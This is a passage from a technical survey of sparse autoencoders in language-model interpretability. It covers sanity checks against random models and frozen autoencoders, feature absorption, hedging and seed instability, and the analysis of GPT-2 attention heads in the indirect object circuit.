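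In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model. Several reconstruction measures were also similar. In a further control, where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, the labels scored close to chance, so the scorer was not approving everything.

The control also suggests why a random transformer can have latents with good labels. In an ordinary random model, a word such as "cat" has the same embedding every time it appears. The random layers scramble the embedding but leave it recognisable, so an autoencoder can find a latent for which "the word 'cat'" is a correct label. Heap and colleagues showed with toy data that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and perhaps add to it, but they did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

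They did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones: the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. A latent active on a single word has an entropy of zero, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it stayed low, because the latents in both early and late layers were about single words.

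So a high labelling score shows that the latents have describable patterns, but showing that the model learned those patterns takes further evidence. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not rule out that autoencoders find something extra in trained models. The scores for trained and random models also do not always overlap. Scores for random models were noticeably lower at the smallest Pythia sizes, and Bricken and colleagues had found that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

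### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model and randomised the autoencoder. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction is a random vector that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
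- In the frozen encoder, the vectors that detect each latent are random and fixed, and training adjusts only thresholds and directions.

If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's features, fully trained autoencoders should score much better on them. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
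|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On labelling, the best restricted version scored 0.87 and full training scored 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. Each score comes from a single run with 200 latents, so the exact gap is uncertain.

The paper's main comparisons use whichever restricted version did best on each test, but no single version matched full training on all of them. The frozen decoder nearly matched it on probing but was far behind on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models, two designs and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The gap in probing was wider at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where full training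 scored 0.81 and the best restricted version scored 0.76.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore turn each latent a good part of the way towards a real feature, and the encoder is free to learn when the latent should be active. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with the feature. The scores were then 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so partial alignment probably doesn't explain the whole result.

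Two controls in Chanin's audit help explain the remaining results. The first shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, giving each latent another latent's direction. Its probing and labelling scores did not change, because both tests use only the encoder. Its score on RAVEL, which uses the decoder, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. Good probing scores from an autoencoder with a frozen decoder are therefore less surprising than they look, since its encoder was still trained. The second control randomised both the encoder and the decoder while keeping the same L0, and it scored clearly worse on all six tests. The score for probing with five latents fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and the labelling score fell from 0.79 to 0.69.

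Training the autoencoder makes a difference, but much of a typical score comes from having tens of thousands of latents to choose from. Among that many random latents, a few will track a given profession or language fairly well by chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that comparisons with random autoencoders and with random language models test for different sources of apparent interpretability, so passing one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

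Korznikov and colleagues rightly describe their results as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves. A labelling score of 0.90 isn't enough to validate a dictionary when a version with heavily restricted directions scores 0.87, but the small difference doesn't show that the fully trained latents are meaningless. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new design, running several seeds, and reporting the gap on each test. Until papers include these comparisons, absolute scores on these tests are hard to interpret.

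### Recovering known features

Tests with the frozen versions don't show how many of a model's features a dictionary captures. To measure this, Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data, so a perfect dictionary was possible.

When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was solvable. The other three had learned dictionaries that reconstructed the activations fairly well from the wrong directions.

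A more realistic version made some features far more common than others, with frequencies from about one in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. Much of this mismatch comes from the frequencies. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the features. Explained variance is therefore the wrong measure for someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a particular kind of deception.

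The percentages shouldn't be applied to language models. The artificial data have one active feature for every five dimensions, while the autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B used one active latent for every 14, so the artificial features interfere with one another more. They also occur independently, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*, whose features are correlated and form hierarchies. As before, TopK came closest to the true features and the other designs matched them poorly, despite explaining 77% to 89% of the variance.

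*SynthSAEBench* presents tests on artificial data as a lower bound. The artificial features are directions by construction, so a design that can't find them is unlikely to work in a real model, where features may not be directions. Success on artificial data is much weaker evidence that a design will work in a real model. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the restricted and fully trained versions was about the same for TopK as for the other designs, which suggests that TopK's advantage came from the artificial setup.

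## Split, absorbed, missing and unstable features

A dictionary with readable labels, good reconstructions and a sensible L0 can still divide a model's concepts incorrectly. This is most harmful in circuit explanations, which name particular latents as the steps of a computation. If a latent labelled "starts with S" stays inactive on some words that start with S, an explanation that uses it fails on those words, and readers can't tell this from the label.

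### Splitting

As a dictionary grows, one latent often becomes several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Bricken and colleagues. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar split in a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, which has one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with an uppercase "L".

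They detect splits by training a classifier on the single best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. They count a split when adding a latent raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tokens that fit the concept, with recall, the share of tokens fitting the concept that are flagged.) For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and further latents added less than 0.01 each. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

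Splitting is often harmless, since the resulting latents are easy to find and a researcher may prefer the finer units. In circuit analysis, however, it can cause a researcher to miss a real step. Suppose a general latent adds 2 to the logit difference on every prompt, and a larger dictionary replaces it with ten latents that each add 2 on a different tenth of the prompts. Each of the ten has an average effect of 0.2 across all prompts. A researcher who keeps only latents with an average effect above 0.5 would drop all ten.

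### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still present and looks right, but it fails to activate on some relevant inputs, where a narrower latent activates instead.

The incentive comes from sparsity. Let $s$ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and $w$ its direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. On "sugar", the relevant part of the activation is $s$. On "short" it is $s + w$, because "short" always starts with S. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

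| Dictionary | Latents active on "sugar" | Latents active on "short" | Total activity on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions $s$ and $w$ | S latent at 1 | S latent at 1, "short" latent at 1 | 2 |
| "Short" latent points along $s + w$ | S latent at 1 | "short" latent at 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses one active latent on "short" instead of two. To move from the first dictionary to the second, training has to turn the "short" latent's direction from $w$ to $s + w$ and raise its activity to match. It also has to change the S latent's detection vector from $s$ to $s - w$, which scores 1 on "sugar" and 0 on "short". These changes lower the loss when there is an L1 penalty. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty, but it can use the spare latent to reconstruct something else.

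Chanin and colleagues proved, for a slightly simpler version of this case, that changing gradually from the separate dictionary to the absorbed one keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the L1 penalty at every step. Gradient descent therefore favours absorption. They confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four exactly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, its latent absorbed the more general feature. Absorption can also be partial. When the narrower feature appeared with the general one 95% of the time and alone otherwise, the general latent stayed active when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

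"A is for Absorption" tested for absorption in a real model with a spelling task. Each prompt gave Gemma 2 2B the first letters of a few example words, such as T for "tartan", and asked for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". For each letter, the paper compared a linear probe, trained on the residual stream at the word's token, with the latent whose detection vector was most similar to the probe. No Gemma Scope autoencoder had first-letter latents as accurate as the probes. Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 were usually right when active but missed many words, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 missed fewer words but were more often wrong when active.

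In one example, a layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59 has a latent for "starts with S" with an F1 of 0.81. This latent is active on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. A latent for variants of "short" is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it is about five times as active, so it supplies roughly as much of the probe's direction. Ablating it lowered the score for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the probe's direction from it, ablating the remainder had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent.

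To measure how common this is, they define a rate:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another latent has absorbed the letter}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

A word counts in the numerator if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent, pointing at least slightly along the probe, has by far the largest ablation effect. Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate rose as the dictionary got wider and as L0 fell, and no combination of width and L0 eliminated absorption. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb the letter. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention heads have moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt. The same tests are now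 widely used, for example in *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a dictionary with a built-in hierarchy.

Because of absorption, a circuit explanation of the spelling task would need the S latent and another latent for each absorbed word, even if the model uses the same direction for all of them. Ablating the S latent would leave "short" almost unaffected, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model spells "short" by a separate mechanism. The gaps matter even more when monitoring a model with a latent for, say, deception, because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive latent does not mean that the information is absent.

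### Hedging and the Matryoshka repair

Narrower dictionaries have less absorption but more feature hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that if two features are correlated and the dictionary has room for only one, the latent for that one also picks up part of the other.

As when L0 is too low, the cause is that a mixed direction has a lower average reconstruction error than a correct one. Suppose a dictionary has a single latent, and a general feature is present alone in 30% of activations and together with a narrower feature in another 10%. Mixing some of the narrower feature into the latent lowers the average squared error from 0.10 to 0.07, and a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't change which direction is best.

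The features missing from a real dictionary are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging by adding latents that could learn some of them. They continued training autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with and without 64 extra latents. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new ones learned, their directions should change along the new latents' directions by more than chance would predict. This happened at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the effect was much larger at 4,096 latents and below. In one case, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of this direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

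Hedging causes circuit analyses to attribute some effects to the wrong features. Ablating a hedged latent removes the feature in its label and small parts of several others, so some of the damage is unrelated to the label. The explanation can then include connections that don't exist in the model.

Matryoshka autoencoders were designed with absorption in mind. Their latents come in nested groups, such as the first 128, the first 512, and so on up to the whole dictionary, and each group has to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

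$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the standard design sets every $\beta_m$ to 1. Common, general features tend to end up in the small inner groups. If the S latent is in the first 128 and the "short" latent is not, then failing to activate the S latent on "short" now increases the loss, because the inner reconstruction would lack the S direction.

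This makes absorption less common but doesn't eliminate it, especially at a low L0. On Pythia-160M, the unmasked Matryoshka autoencoders of Narayanaswamy and colleagues scored 86.1 for freedom from absorption at an L0 of 20 and 97.4 at an L0 of 160. The fix also makes hedging worse, because each inner group is in effect a very narrow dictionary.

Hedging adds some of the narrower feature to the general latent's detection vector, and absorption subtracts some. *Feature Hedging* therefore proposes giving the inner groups less weight, so that the two effects roughly cancel. With one general feature and three narrower ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, weighting each group about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing, splitting and targeted probe perturbation than either the standard Matryoshka design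 or an ordinary autoencoder. The first two measures are better evidence, because Chanin's later audit found targeted probe perturbation unreliable. But a single weight can't balance every pair of features, so both faults remain.

### The same data, different latents

The faults so far follow from the loss, but the features an autoencoder learns can also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They paired each latent with its best counterpart in the other dictionary and called it shared if its detection vector and decoder direction both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that counterpart's.

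By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

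Latents without a counterpart had lower-scoring labels on average, but some labels scored well, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases (0.865 on detection). A single dictionary therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would have found. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every Gemma Scope autoencoder, which may make those dictionaries look more alike than dictionaries trained with different seeds would.

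In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more detailed and more encouraging results. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2, and called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the dictionaries were smaller and the test is easier to pass, since it ignores the detection vector.

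Stable latents also contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones, whose labels more often described phrases or grammatical roles.

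How much of a dictionary recurs depends on the design:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The old ReLU design, whose shrinkage the newer designs were meant to fix, is the most reproducible and the least accurate. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same order on GPT-2 Small at an L0 of about 32, with consistency scores across seeds of 0.91 for ReLU and 0.83 for TopK. Matryoshka autoencoders scored only 0.71, which is another drawback of that fix. More training does not eliminate unstable features either. In the TopK setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

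When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, but labels could still score highly. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a high-scoring label that a latent reflects something the model learned.

Two researchers who follow the same procedure on the same model may identify different latents as the steps of a circuit. One precaution is to repeat the analysis with a second seed and trust only the parts that appear both times. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the most reproducible latents of many runs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary.

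### Is there one correct set of units?

Researchers dispute whether a correct dictionary exists at all. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats a version of uniqueness as the minimum requirement, under which independent training runs with unlimited data should give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its directions. Classical dictionary-learning algorithms often meet this standard, but sparse autoencoders can give different results on each run.

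Leask and colleagues tested completeness by moving latents between autoencoders of different sizes, a method they call stitching. Their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries had from 768 to 98,304 latents. Adding some latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved its reconstruction, so the smaller one had been missing information. Adding others made reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had. These worked only as replacements for similar latents. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 with the nearest existing latent roughly separated the two kinds.

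Leask and colleagues dispute atomicity on the grounds that larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, with only one active at a time. This is sparser, but "blue square" is not a basic unit. To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that making dictionaries larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, and advised researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

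Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of a few atomic features from a large fixed set, and prove that a dictionary too small for the whole set still recovers the most common ones. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is active, a good dictionary with $m$ latents recovers the feature whenever

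$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of everything beyond the $m$ most common features. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, a dictionary of 131,072 latents is sure to recover only about the 362 most common features, although many more were recovered in simulations. The proof also requires the dictionary to have the right L0.

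The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones, and Peng and colleagues found that they largely do. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components shared at most 15%.

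A second prediction, about splitting, is that general features that disappear as a dictionary grows will return when it grows further. The table shows how many words with each two-letter prefix activated the main latent for words starting with "a".

| Latents | L0 | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

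They suggest that the smallest dictionary has one latent for the whole family, while the middle one saves space by merging the general feature with each narrower one. Only the largest has room for a separate latent for each feature. But L0 also rose from 32 to 128, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the higher L0, the dip disappeared. The result is therefore better evidence that too low an L0 causes splitting than that a wider dictionary fixes it.

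These findings conflict less with the seed experiments than they seem to. About 70% of 4,096 directions is roughly 2,900, or about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. A large dictionary could learn all of these with every seed and still have tens of thousands of rare latents that change from seed to seed. In both sets of results, common latents also recur more often than rare ones, though Paulo and Belrose saw many exceptions.

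Other differences are harder to explain. Peng and colleagues did not study the token-by-token activations that circuit research uses, and they name the residual stream as a natural next step. Their theory suggests that raising L0 towards the right value should make dictionaries more alike. In GPT-2, raising it from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share of TopK latents from 62% to 50%. This drop fits the theory only if the right L0 for those dictionaries is below 80, or if the extra active latents mostly represent rare features.

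Researchers could settle much of this by training sparse autoencoders on residual streams with several seeds at each width, tuning L0 each time, and counting matches separately for common and rare latents. If the common latents recur across both seeds and widths, they form a reproducible core, and circuits built from them would not depend on an arbitrary choice of dictionary. The evidence so far supports such a core in embedding models and, across seeds only, in GPT-2, but it doesn't support treating a whole dictionary as the model's list of concepts.

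### Features that need more than one direction

Some instability may arise because the feature being described is not a single direction. Leask and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues (2024), who found that a cluster of latents in GPT-2 jointly reconstructs the days of the week as points in a cycle, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday.

If the days of the week lie on a circle in two dimensions, an autoencoder can represent them in many ways. It could use seven latents, each pointing at one day, or four latents pointing in the positive and negative directions of a horizontal and a vertical axis, with at most two active at a time. Rotating these axes by 20 degrees would give four different latents that reconstruct every day just as exactly. Because the reconstruction error is the same for either rotation, the random seed can determine which one the autoencoder learns.

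Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 features that had their own directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the plane they spanned was much more consistent across runs. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents from one run lie mostly in the same subspace as those from another, and that subspace has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents span. These results show that planes and other shared subspaces can produce unstable latents, but they don't show that all unstable latents arise this way.

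Peng and colleagues reply that curved structure is compatible with atomic features, because correlated activity among ordinary directions is enough to produce it. Small sets of their latents do trace out dates and colours, but a researcher would have to look at each set together to see the shape.

A circuit drawn with single latents can fail to show the model's computation. Suppose a model answers "What day is two days after Friday?" by rotating a point around a circle that represents the days of the week. With one latent per day, the circuit would have a separate connection for each combination of starting day and number of days. It would look like a memorised table and would not show the rotation that explains all the connections. Such cases call for treating a group of latents as one unit and ablating or patching the whole subspace instead of one direction at a time.

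### What the error term contains

The reconstruction error can be large. Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained unmasked Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B, and these left 46% of the variance unexplained at an L0 of 20 and 30% at an L0 of 160.

This error matters to an explanation because some of it is missing features rather than random noise. The stitching experiments show this, since adding latents from a larger dictionary reduces the error. Widening the dictionary may not remove the rest. According to *Feature Hedging*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the error may also have a nonlinear part. *A is for Absorption* describes the same finding as error that does not all break down into linear directions. More latents of the usual kind would not obviously help with that part, because each can only add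 one more direction to the sum.

The language model uses the whole activation, including the error, which is the part the autoencoder misses. A circuit made only of latents can therefore leave out a step that depends on information in the error, and the remaining latents may appear to have effects that they don't have. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction also changes the model under study, so Chanin and colleagues added the error back during their spelling experiments. Circuit researchers usually also give the error its own node. This node shows how much of an effect the latents don't explain, but it has no label, so a circuit that relies heavily on it is still unexplained at that point.

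## Explaining what attention heads write

The indirect object circuit is a good test of whether latents improve an explanation, because researchers already knew which heads take part but not what their positional signal encodes. Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 Small and used the latents to study this signal and the roles of individual heads. They formed hypotheses from the latents, then tested them with experiments on the model without any autoencoder. Faults in the dictionary, such as absorption or dependence on the random seed, could therefore have led to a wrong hypothesis but could not have helped it pass the tests.

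### One dictionary for all the heads in a layer

Kissane and colleagues trained each layer's autoencoder on the mixtures of values from the layer's 12 heads, taken before the output matrix. Each mixture is 64 numbers long, and they joined the 12 end to end to make an input of 768 numbers.

The researchers trained one autoencoder on the outputs of all the heads, before the output matrix adds their contributions together, so a latent's direction shows which heads it came from. They expected the same features on either side of the matrix because it is linear. Training a separate autoencoder for each head would also preserve the heads' identities, but would split up any feature that several heads write jointly. For example, one latent in a two-layer model is active inside questions that start with "Which" and mainly raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than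 10% of the variation in its activity, so separate autoencoders would have had to represent this feature in three pieces.

Most of the dictionaries had 24,576 latents, and those for layers 5 and 7 had twice as many. Their L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and each took one night to train on a single GPU.

Training before the output matrix may also leave fewer dead latents. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured the effective rank of activations, which is roughly the number of directions over which they vary. After the output matrix, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The output matrix causes part of this collapse. Sites with a lower effective rank also had more dead latents, perhaps because many latents start out pointing in directions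 the activations hardly use. In a dictionary of a million latents for Llama-3.1-8B, 87% were dead. Starting all the latents inside the well-used subspace, and using an optimiser that skips latents with no gradient, cut this to under 1%.

### Tracing a latent to heads and tokens

Because the heads' outputs are joined end to end, a latent's direction $d_i$ can be cut into 12 slices, $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,12}$, one for each head. The share of the latent that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

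$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

If a latent's slices have length 0.8 for one head, 0.6 for another and zero for the rest, the two heads' shares are 57% (0.8/1.4) and 43% (0.6/1.4). This head attribution uses only the autoencoder's weights, so each latent's shares are fixed and can't show which head activated it on a particular token.

Direct feature attribution does that. It cuts the latent's detection vector $w_i$ into slices in the same way. Leaving out the biases, the latent's score before the ReLU is then a sum with one term per head, where $z_k$ is head $k$'s mixture:

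$$w_i^T z = \sum_k w_{i,k}^T z_k$$

Each mixture is itself a sum over earlier tokens, weighted by the attention pattern, so the score also splits by source token. The contribution of the token at position $s$ to a latent at position $t$ is

$$\sum_k A^k_{t,s}\; w_{i,k}^T W_V^k\, x_s$$

where $A^k_{t,s}$ is the weight that head $k$ gives to position $s$. The split is exact, but it takes the attention pattern as given and doesn't explain why the head attended there.

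For the latent labelled "'board' is next by induction", one induction head, 1.6, accounted for 94% of the variation in the score over 10 million tokens. Most of the variation, and nearly all of it for strong activations, came from earlier occurrences of "board". Head attribution also helped find similar latents. In the same dictionary, head 1.6 had a share of at least 60% in 586 latents, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction. Among 500 latents where its share was below 10%, only 3 passed.

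A single contribution to a latent's activity can exceed 100% of the total when other contributions are negative. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced a GPT-2 latent that is active inside square brackets. In text such as "[1 [2] 3]", a latent for the opening bracket contributed 314% of the activity at "3", and a latent for the closing bracket cancelled most of the excess.

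### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads, using head attribution to choose ten latents for each. Of these heads, 14 had a single theme, 8 had a single theme with one or two exceptions, 4 had exactly two themes, and the other 118 were more mixed.

Two unrelated latents are reasonable evidence that a head has more than one job, but a head with ten related latents may also have more than one. The method also leaves out latents that several heads share. The count depends, too, on how broadly the reader defines a job. For example, all ten latents for head 5.10 track the subject of the text. The annotator classed the head as mixed because the subjects were unrelated, but keeping track of the subject could fairly be described as a single job. The ablation of head 10.2 on digit copying and web addresses avoids this problem because those tasks have little in common,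 but it confirms the finding for only one head.

### Long and short induction

Language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. In layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, the latents most closely tied to head 5.1 suggested that it differs from head 5.5. These latents were active where at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as when completing "A B C … A B" with "C".

Kissane and colleagues tested this on repeated sequences of random tokens, measuring each head's attention to the token that induction would copy. Head 5.1 gave that token an attention weight below 0.3 when only one token matched, and above 0.7 when two or more matched. Head 5.5 gave it a weight of about 0.7 with only one match.

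They then took natural text with matches of at least two tokens and replaced one matching token with a random one, leaving a single-token match. The attention of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. So 5.1 mostly depends on matches of two or more tokens, while 5.5 also responds to single-token matches.

This may explain why the indirect object circuit contains head 5.5 but not 5.1, since only one token, "John", matches in those sentences. It also fits a separate example from Ge and colleagues, in which a latent predicts the "M" at the end of a repeated "in WebM". Two tokens match in that example, "in" and "Web", and most of the latent's activity came through head 5.1.

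### Changing one latent and keeping the error

The search for the positional signal required ablating latents one at a time. To ablate latent $j$, Kissane and colleagues set its activity to zero in the reconstruction $\hat{z}$ of the joined output $z$ and kept everything else, including the error $\varepsilon$:

$$z' = \hat{z} - f_j d_j + \varepsilon = z - f_j d_j$$

The model receives its own activation $z$ minus one latent's contribution, $f_j d_j$. Passing on only the edited reconstruction would have given the model $z - f_j d_j - \varepsilon$, and the result would have mixed the effect of removing the latent with the effect of removing the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$.

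Suppose the logit difference is normally 3.5, removing the latent lowers it by 0.3, and leaving out the SAE's reconstruction error lowers it by another 0.5. A run without either gives about 2.7, and comparing it with the normal model would wrongly attribute the whole 0.8 drop to the latent. Comparing two runs that both leave out the error avoids this mistake, but it measures the latent's effect in a degraded model, where later heads may behave differently.

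Keeping the error can also make the measured effect of removing a latent too small. If the error contains part of the same feature, that part stays in place when the latent is removed.

With thousands of latents, a separate run for each one takes a long time. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses a version of the same idea that works with gradients. It replaces a residual-stream activation $x$ with

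$$\tilde{x} = x + \hat{x} - \text{sg}(\hat{x})$$

where sg marks a copy that the gradient calculation treats as a constant. The two copies of the reconstruction cancel, so the model runs on exactly its normal activation, but gradients can still flow back to every latent through the first copy. Multiplying each latent's gradient by the change in its activity between two prompts estimates its effect on the output. One backward pass covers all the latents. The estimate assumes that effects are linear, so it is better for finding candidates than for measuring them.

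### What the positional signal encodes

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in the output of layer 5 at the second occurrence of the repeated name. Hundreds of latents were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated individually. Removing the SAE's reconstruction error had little effect by comparison. The same three latents stood out in path patching, which measured their effect through the values of the S-inhibition heads.

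Two of the latents mattered when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary … John", and the third when it came second, as in "Mary and John … John". In ordinary text, all three are active on repeated tokens, the first two when the earlier occurrence came before "and" and the third when it came after. This suggested that the positional signal indicates which side of "and" the repeated name was on. Ablation also identified latents of this kind in layers 3 and 6.

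To test the idea without the autoencoder, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the same position with outputs from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the difference when the outputs of both layers at that position are set to zero.

| What differs in the altered prompt | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| All the names, extra text before the sentence, and extra text between the two occurrences | 93% |
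| Only "and", replaced with "alongside" | 43% |
| Only "and", replaced with "plus" | 68% |
| Only "and", replaced with "including" | 29% |

The first row rules out absolute position and the distance between the two occurrences, because the extra text changed both. The other rows are evidence against a more general signal, such as "this was the second name in the sentence", because replacing "and" leaves the order of the names unchanged. Three other replacements ("with", "besides" and a comma) kept between 33% and 47%.

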